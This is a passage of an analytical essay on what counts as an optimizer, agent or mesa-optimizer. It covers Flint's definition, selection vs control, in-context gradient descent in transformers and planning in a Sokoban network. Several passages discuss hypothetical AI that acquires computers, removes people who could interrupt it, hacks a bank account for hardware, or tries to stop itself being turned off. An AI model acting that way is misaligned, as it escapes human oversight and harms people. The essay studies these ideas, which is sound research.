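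Retargetability, the third dimension, brings back something like an agent, as Flint recognizes. If a small change can swap one target for another, the target must depend on some small part of the system, and the rest must be able to work with many targets. This partly resembles Hubinger and colleagues' picture of an objective stored inside a system that searches for ways to achieve it, though a retargetable system needn't search. Retargetability still seems a better sign of agency than duality. One commenter pointed out that a well-built AI should survive losing a server or having some of its data corrupted, so its engine need not be fragile. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

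### What the definition includes

*The ground of optimization* treats optimizing systems as a subset of AI systems, and goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. Drexler's face recognizer is an AI system but not an optimizing system, because it doesn't steer anything toward a target. A robot moving a ball to a chosen spot is a goal-directed agent. Flint's example of an optimizing system that isn't an agent is a tree, but a tree isn't an AI system either, so the nesting can't be quite right. A review published with the post asked for an example of an AI system that is an optimizing system but not an agent, and said that Flint hadn't given one.

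Another commenter doubted that the tree belonged in the middle category. Trees grow toward light and water and drop their leaves as the seasons change, so they may well model their surroundings to some extent. The lack of a separate engine doesn't settle whether a tree is an agent.

The bottle cap is easier to exclude. Flint takes the basin to be all the arrangements with the water inside the bottle. The target set is the same, so the water isn't moving from a larger set into a smaller one. If you put one molecule outside, the cap won't bring it back. Flint's definition handles this case better than the effects test that Filan criticized.

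### Objections

One commenter objected mainly that Flint's definition requires time to pass. A program could minimize (x − 3)² by computing the slope, 2(x − 3), solving for where it equals zero, and printing 3. This looks like optimization, but the program has no series of improving guesses to disturb. The commenter added that a mathematical optimization problem, such as finding the largest value of a function, is stated without reference to time, so it would be surprising if solving one had to involve time.

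A reader suggested treating the computer's initial state as the starting point, since any program moves its computer through a series of physical states. This supplies a trajectory, but it makes the definition very easy to satisfy. Another reader noted that a program which repeatedly sets a variable to 0 has only one target, and its basin can be made as large as you like by using a larger variable. A third suggestion was to accept the restriction and use "maximizer" for something that finds the best answer outright and "optimizer" for something that improves step by step. The algebraic program is also a difficult case for the 2019 definition, because it doesn't obviously search through options.

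The word "small" causes more trouble. To say that the target set is smaller than the basin, you need a way to measure both, and the obvious measure, counting the possible arrangements of every atom, doesn't work. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, its energy turns into heat, and the warmed molecules can be arranged in more ways than before, so the final set is no smaller than the initial one. A commenter made the same point about a mushroom growing in a sealed container of dirt and air, and concluded that no closed physical system meets the definition. The ball does meet it if you count only the ball's positions, but then somebody has to decide what to count. This is probably the most serious objection, because Filan wanted a definition that didn't depend on the observer.

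Flint considered a related worry, that any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, and proposed either assuming an outside power source or judging the system only up to a fixed time. Neither change provides a way to measure the sets.

The post also words its definition in more than one way. The introduction requires a "small" target set and a "broad" basin, while the section that formally defines the term requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. The difference matters for the universe as a whole, which tends toward maximum disorder. Nearly all its possible arrangements are already close to that state, so the target set fills almost the entire basin, and the universe fails the introduction's version but arguably meets the formal one. Flint says it doesn't qualify, or is perhaps an extremely weak optimizing system.

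Flint's definition also relies on a fixed set of target states, which some goals don't have. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target state, because at any speed they would try to go faster. Several commenters therefore wanted to replace the target set with a ranking of states. Flint worried that every system would then count as an optimizing system, since one can always invent a ranking that the system happens to move up. Flint also thought it important to keep the idea of a system that returns to its course after being disturbed.

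In a review published with *The ground of optimization*, the reviewer argued that the definition leaves out what matters most about AI, and proposed that agency is optimization plus learning. On this view, an agent can steer many possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition that leaves out learning counts bacteria as optimizing for infection and runaway global warming as optimizing for higher temperatures, which groups very different risks together. The reviewer seems right about agency, but Flint hadn't claimed to define it. When asked about a black hole swallowing a galaxy, Flint agreed that it would be an optimizing system, and that the definition was therefore not yet a good account of agency.

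Shah suggested a way to apply the idea of optimizing systems to AI. A program performs a task if adding it to an environment turns the two together into an optimizing system for that task, and the more tasks it can perform, the more general it is. Shah liked that this definition makes "search" and "mesa-objective" less central. Its drawback is that it can't easily express what a system is trying to do, because it refers only to outcomes.

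### A version for the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tries to make robustness and retargetability exact in a very simple world. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, which all update together according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Some of its well-known patterns resemble Flint's examples:

| Flint's example | Pattern | What the pattern does | Optimizing system? |
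|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | Stays as it is until something hits it | No |
| Satellite | Glider | Travels in a line, and doesn't return to it if deflected | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Destroys gliders that hit it and survives | Yes |
| Ball with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would move around looking for patterns to destroy | Yes |

The formal definition uses a pattern, a set of contexts to place it in, and a property, meaning a set of acceptable states of the grid. The pattern is robust for the property within those contexts if, starting with the pattern in any of them, the grid eventually reaches an acceptable state. For example, an eater is robust for "nothing on the board except the eater" in contexts that contain only gliders heading toward it. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts in which the pattern is robust for the property. A perturbation,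 such as a glider that will hit the pattern 50 steps later, is part of the context.

A pattern is retargetable for a set of properties if, for each property, a small change makes the pattern robust for that property in the same set of contexts. You can rotate a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, to fire into any quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a general computer can produce a different output if you change its input. This second example suggests a trade-off between retargetability and robustness. A context that changes the input also changes the target, so a system that is easy to retarget on purpose may also be easy to retarget by accident.

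*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes Flint's idea precise, but has to bring back the division Flint wanted to avoid. In a fixed world, you can't ask what a pattern would do elsewhere until you have decided which cells belong to the pattern and which to its surroundings. The post calls the pattern the agent and the surroundings its environment, although nothing in the grid marks the boundary between them. It also leaves "size" undefined after considering several measures, including the number of states in a set and the length of the set's shortest description. The original version counted an empty board as an optimizing system, since small groups of live cells die out and leave it empty again. An edit withdrew this because every finite pattern would qualify for the same reason.

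### Dovetail's separate terms

Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, now uses separate terms for what Flint's definition covers and what it leaves out. The terms appear in a wiki by Alex Altair, who asks readers in *About this wiki* to treat the wiki's statements about agents and optimization as the group's opinion, because researchers in the field agree on very little.

Dovetail's *Optimization* defines an optimizing system as one whose states move up a given ranking over time. This replaces Flint's target set with the kind of ranking commenters had asked for, so the definition covers the traveler who always wants to go faster. Dovetail also brings back the term "optimizer" in a narrower sense, for a region of the system that one can hold responsible for the optimization. The test in *Optimizer* is to compare two states that differ only in that region and see whether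 one leads to optimization and the other doesn't. A ball stuck behind a barrier will reach the bottom of the valley if a working robot is there but not if the robot is broken, so the robot is an optimizer. The wiki still warns against assuming that every optimizing system contains an optimizer.

According to *Agent*, an agent needs much more: a boundary, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and some mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The argument for the world model is that the same actions can help in one environment and do harm in another, so anything that succeeds across many environments must use information to work out which one it is in. The review makes a similar point about learning. Whether success across many environments guarantees that a system has an agent's structure is an open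 problem. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, the idea is older than the field of agent foundations, where Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019.

The group accepts that simple attractors count as optimization, though *Defining optimization* calls them boring cases and agents the more interesting class. It also says that attractors "represent optimizers", which doesn't fit the wiki's own distinction between optimizers and optimizing systems, so even a group trying to use the words consistently sometimes slips. Its list of difficult cases still includes the bottle cap, and the possibility of choosing a ranking after the fact so that whatever happened counts as the goal. Dovetail also uses the distinction to order its work. Since successful agents are optimizers, *Defining agents* suggests learning to detect optimization first.

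### Applying the test to language models

A 2026 forum exchange, *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, applies Flint's idea to language models. The asker wanted to know whether there is an accepted threshold for counting something as an optimizer, or whether it depends on the observer. The respondent said this is an open research question, but that, roughly, a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target from different starting conditions and despite obstacles. By this test, a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) is less of an optimizer than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Changing the base model's prompt completely changes what it does, while AlphaGo always plays to win. The asker replied that the difference was starting to look like a matter of degree.

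The comparison depends on treating the prompt as a starting condition. You could also treat the prompt as the part of the system that sets the target. Changing it would then be like flipping the sign in the robot's code, and the base model would be highly retargetable. To test whether the model is also robust, you would keep the prompt fixed and change something else, for example by inserting a mistake halfway through its answer. A language model running as an agent, which keeps revising a program until it passes its tests, might recover from many such changes. The same network could then count as a weak optimizer in one setup and a strong one in another. Flint's definition should lead us to expect this, because it applies to the whole system and not to the network alone.

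## Other distinctions, and the confusions they address

Flint's square-root program and house builders are both optimizing systems, although the program changes only a number in a computer's memory while the builders change the world around them. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had asked people to keep such cases apart in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), a year before Flint's post. Skalse wrote that the word can mean a system that solves a computational problem or a system that pushes its environment in some direction, and added that the co-authors knew of this difference while working on the paper.

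### Solving a problem and steering the world

A linear program solver is an optimizer in the computational sense. Given a factory's materials and prices, for example, it can find the most profitable mix of products. A person is an optimizer in the other sense, because people's actions reliably move their surroundings toward what they want.

A system can run an optimization algorithm without steering its environment toward a particular outcome, and the reverse is also possible. If you connected a linear program solver to a video game and turned its outputs into moves, you would have no reason to expect the moves to push the game in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement learning system can keep a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. It will eventually push the game toward high rewards, although Skalse says that it runs no optimization algorithm internally.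 That claim is slightly too strong, since picking the highest number in a row of the table is a very small search. Mikulik had the same difficulty with the DQN agent.

Skalse's example of the confusion is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about "tool AI", software meant to be used as an instrument rather than to act on its own. Bostrom suggests that a powerful enough program might start planning how to run its own search, and might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Skalse says the passage doesn't explain how a very good solver becomes something that steers the world. To acquire more computers, a program would need some representation of the outside world, options that affect it, and a reason to choose among them by those effects. It could get much better at linear programming without any of these.

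One commenter replied that a solver exists only as matter arranged in a certain way, so running it always means rearranging part of the physical world. On this view, every solver already optimizes its environment, and engineers have merely confined it to a small part of that environment. Skalse had expected this objection and answered it by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first might even be the better solver, so the difference between them isn't one of power. Another reader added that every computer changes its surroundings by running, but optimizes them only if it systematically brings about some particular state.

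I think these answers rebut the general claim, but the comments also include a more specific case. Suppose a program searches for whatever procedure will produce an answer soonest. One candidate procedure might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, reach a nearby router, hack a bank account and order faster hardware. If the search predicts that this procedure will save time, the program will choose it, and a solver will have started to steer the world. As a remedy, the commenter who described this case suggested scoring procedures with a fixed formula for estimating speed instead of by how soon the answer would actually arrive. Skalse agreed that the distinction can fail, and wanted people to check whether it does in each case.

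One commenter agreed that a solver won't generally rewrite itself into something that steers the world, but thought gradient descent could make the change from outside, producing a solver early in training and a steering system later. This commenter reserved "optimizer" for solvers and "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. Skalse preferred to call anything that steers its environment "consequentialist" or "goal-directed", which would include the table-based game player.

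### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, made a similar distinction in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Yudkowsky's measure compares an outcome with a space of possibilities, and Demski asked what kind of space that is.

A selection process can try a possibility, see how good it is and discard it. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, builds a candidate solution, scores it, tries another, and outputs a single choice at the end. Trying a bad candidate only wastes time. A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best one, and each turn it makes affects which turns are available later. The other routes are hypothetical, so anyone calculating the missile's optimization power first has to decide what it could have done instead.

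Demski's examples show how this relates to the 2019 definition:

| System | Compares candidates? | Steers a single path? | Optimizer in the 2019 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No |
| Plant | No | Yes | No |
| Guided missile | Probably not; it follows formulas | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes, when it looks ahead | Yes, when it plays | Yes |

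The chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, and Demski calls this design the best way we know to build a powerful controller. The missile is the most awkward case for Hubinger and colleagues, because it can model where its target is and reason about how to hit it, yet has no goal in their sense if it uses formulas instead of search. Demski thought systems become agent-like before they start to search. A learned controller without search might be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan to betray anyone.

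The distinction is meant to keep people from judging a system by the wrong standard. A search should be judged by how well the options it finds score in the system's model of the world, and a controller by how things turn out in the world itself. A route planner with an old map may find the shortest route on the map and still send you to a bridge that no longer exists. Demski also complained, in a comment on Skalse's post, about methods that start out as controllers and then get "improvements" that make sense only for selection. This happens easily because researchers test controllers in simulations, where they can access the environment in ways a real controller can't.

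Demski thought this was pretty much Skalse's distinction. The two distinctions sort most examples the same way, but natural selection seems to be an exception. Demski considers it clearly a case of selection, but its trial and error takes place in living populations, so it also changes the world.

Demski tried several ways to distinguish selection from control precisely and found an exception to each. One was that selection gets perfect feedback and control doesn't, but stochastic gradient descent is a selection process with noisy feedback. Another was that earlier choices affect later options only in control. But a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds is a case of control because every loss counts, even though earlier choices don't change the machines. The most promising version was that only the final result matters in selection, while results along the way matter in control,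 but evolution doesn't fit that. Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, both of which you need for a chess program, and admitted to being "still somewhat confused". One commenter doubted that you can tell much about a machine's behavior from its internal strategy, since a machine built one way can often emulate a machine built the other way.

### Transformers that fit a model to their prompt

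Neither Skalse nor Demski had a trained network to test these ideas on, because in 2019 nobody had found a mesa-optimizer. Some of the first candidates were small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples.

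They gave a network ten inputs, each a list of ten numbers, together with the answers that a random linear rule assigned to them. The network then had to predict the answer for a new input. Each task used a new rule, so memorizing rules was no help. If you start with no rule at all and take one step of gradient descent on the examples, your prediction for the new input is

(learning rate ÷ number of examples) × sum of (answer × similarity of its input to the new input)

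Similarity here means multiplying the two inputs together, number by number, and adding up the results. Suppose the hidden rule is to double a single number, and the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. For a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.4, the formula gives (0.4 ÷ 2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. A linear attention layer, a simplified version of the transformer's main component, computes the same kind of weighted sum. Across 10,000 test tasks, a single trained layer made almost exactly the same predictions as one gradient step. Once the researchers corrected for scale, its weights also matched a set they had worked out by hand.

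This setup trained the network specifically to learn from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. The sequences were artificial, and a new random rule generated each one. The proposed mesa-objective at any point is the total squared error that a candidate rule would have made on the sequence so far:

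L(Φ) = ½ × sum of ‖next item − Φ × current item‖²

A one-layer network again carried out one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network built only from linear attention, replacing the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with a 16-parameter formula caused almost no loss of accuracy. Standard transformers with three and seven layers improved over the course of a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of a theoretical algorithm would. This match is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks. But it is weaker evidence than reading the weights of a single layer, because a different algorithm could produce a similar pattern of improvement.

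These networks can be called optimizers but not agents. They solve an optimization problem internally, but their predictions don't affect what comes next in the sequence, so they have no way to steer it. Even "optimizer" is a slight stretch if the term requires an explicitly represented objective, because the one-layer network computes the direction in which to improve its rule without computing the rule's score. The networks also don't illustrate the danger Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, since the mesa-objective and the training objective both reward accurate prediction.

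It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the evidence for mesa-optimization on simple learning tasks "overwhelming", but finds very little research on complex ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists the idea that models imitate gradient descent as one of several theories of in-context learning.

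### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DRC is a network design that learns the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the rules and no built-in search. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

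In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a model-free network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them to count as planning. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, where it would walk and which way it would push each box. The plans they recovered grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

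To check that the plans affected behavior, they built 200 levels for walking and 200 for pushing a box, each with a short route and a long one. They then edited the network's activity to represent the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the network took the long walking route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% for random edits of the same size. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

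Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found plans in a DRC network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it commits to anything. This is a very mild version of Bostrom's example of a system that acts on its environment to get more computing time. But training had rewarded this network for its moves, so it isn't an example of a pure solver turning into something else.

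Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its activity in 96 grids, called channels, laid out like the game board. In 59 of them, activity on a square means roughly "push or walk this way from here". The network builds a plan in several steps:

- It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
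- It extends these marks square by square into paths.
- When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases part of it.
- When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Strengthening the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 also enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

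Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. I would also call it both an agent and a mesa-optimizer, at least inside the game. It compares possible paths before it moves, and its moves push the board toward a solved state. In Demski's terms, it is a controller that uses selection, like the chess program, except that training produced the search.

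The explicit objective is again the doubtful part. The game deducts 0.1 points for every step, but the path channels don't represent a path's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they join a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues treat activity in the channels as a learned value function, and call its difference from the training reward benign. Someone looking for a separate scoring rule that favors short routes would not find one. Barnett made a similar complaint about looking for objectives in human brains.

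### "Policy" instead of "agent"

In reinforcement learning, a trained system is called an agent, so researchers were calling the Sokoban network an agent well before anyone had found a plan inside it. Alex Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, recommends calling such systems policies instead. Turner thinks agentic systems pose most of the extinction risk from AI, and wants to know which training methods produce them. Calling every trained system an agent assumes the answer. Turner compares this to a detective randomly calling one of the suspects "criminal".

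Calling a system a "policy" doesn't specify how it works. If a policy turned out to look three steps ahead for the plan that yields the most diamonds, Turner would be happy to call it agentic.

Turner considers it a mistake to believe that reinforcement learning tends to create agents while supervised learning, which trains a model on examples of correct answers, does not. Turner held this belief throughout a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. Researchers were already calling policies agents in 1995, long before modern deep learning, so the name can't reflect a discovery about what today's networks learn. Turner leans toward thinking that reinforcement learning can get a model to use its existing abilities together in pursuit of goals, but argues that this needs evidence and that a model trained only to predict text could seek power too.

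Some readers defended the connection. One argued that text prediction corrects a model on every word, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a reward only after many actions. A model trained by reinforcement learning therefore has more freedom in how it earns the reward, and more use for internal goals that guide the intermediate steps. This is a reasonable argument for expecting reinforcement learning to produce agents, and it doesn't depend on the name.

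Others objected to the word itself:

- AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, has a component called a policy network and also a tree search that uses it. One reader thought it would be confusing to call the whole program a policy too. Another replied that a policy is any way of acting that depends on the situation, whether or not it involves search.
- A policy is a function, like source code that nobody is running. One reader said that only a running system, connected to an environment, could be an agent, so calling the policy an agent is a category mistake even when it plans.
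- In some multi-agent systems, several identical agents share one policy. You can't replace "agent" with "policy" there without losing count of them.
- Changing a field's standard vocabulary is expensive. One reader preferred to keep "agent" and say, when it matters, that an agent needn't plan ahead. Another called the proposal "needlessly pedantic and a losing fight".

Turner replied that the post was not a request for the field to change. Each reader can switch terms alone, and Turner had done so for a month without any trouble communicating. Switching seems right for private reasoning about a network that nobody has examined, because it is easy to treat the word "agent" as evidence that the network is one. The choice of word matters less once someone has looked inside. Bush and colleagues have done so with their Sokoban network, and by Turner's own standard they are justified in calling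 it an agent.

### Kapelko's measure of agency

Eduard Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, merges the two concepts again. Kapelko wants to detect mesa-optimizers, and proposes to do it by measuring how agentic a system is. Agency, in this account, arises in a system that minimizes

A = α × curiosity + β × empowerment + γ × mesa

Curiosity measures how far the system's predictions differ from what happens, and an agent seeks out such errors to improve its model. Empowerment measures how much information the system's actions carry about what its sensors will register later. It is high when the system has many options and each has a predictable result. The last term stands for the goals of any mesa-optimizers inside the system, and the Greek letters are weights. The formula's signs are a problem, because a system that minimized A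 would reduce its own empowerment unless β were negative.

To score a system, you find the reward function it behaves as if it were maximizing and measure its distance from an ideal agent's reward function. The comparison uses STARC, a method Skalse helped develop, which ignores differences that don't affect behavior. Kapelko then defines a mesa-optimizer as a function "close" to the ideal agentic one.

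The transformers of von Oswald and colleagues are among the clearest learned optimizers found so far, but their outputs don't affect their later inputs, so their empowerment is zero and the metric would probably miss them. It could also give a high score to a system that explores widely and keeps its options open by following fixed rules, with no internal search. In Skalse's terms, the metric tests whether a system steers its environment, but it is presented as a test for solvers.

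Kapelko also suggests that the more agentic part of a system is the outer optimizer and the less agentic parts are inner ones. For Hubinger and colleagues, the outer optimizer is the training process, which is hardly an agent. If a trained network planned its own actions, Kapelko's rule would label the two backwards, with the network as the outer optimizer and gradient descent as the inner one.

The paper reports no experiments. The "empirical evidence" mentioned in its abstract is a table that assigns six common instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both. If the assignments are right, the formula might help identify systems that would seek power. Finding out whether a system searches internally would still take work like that of Taufeeque and colleagues on the Sokoban network.
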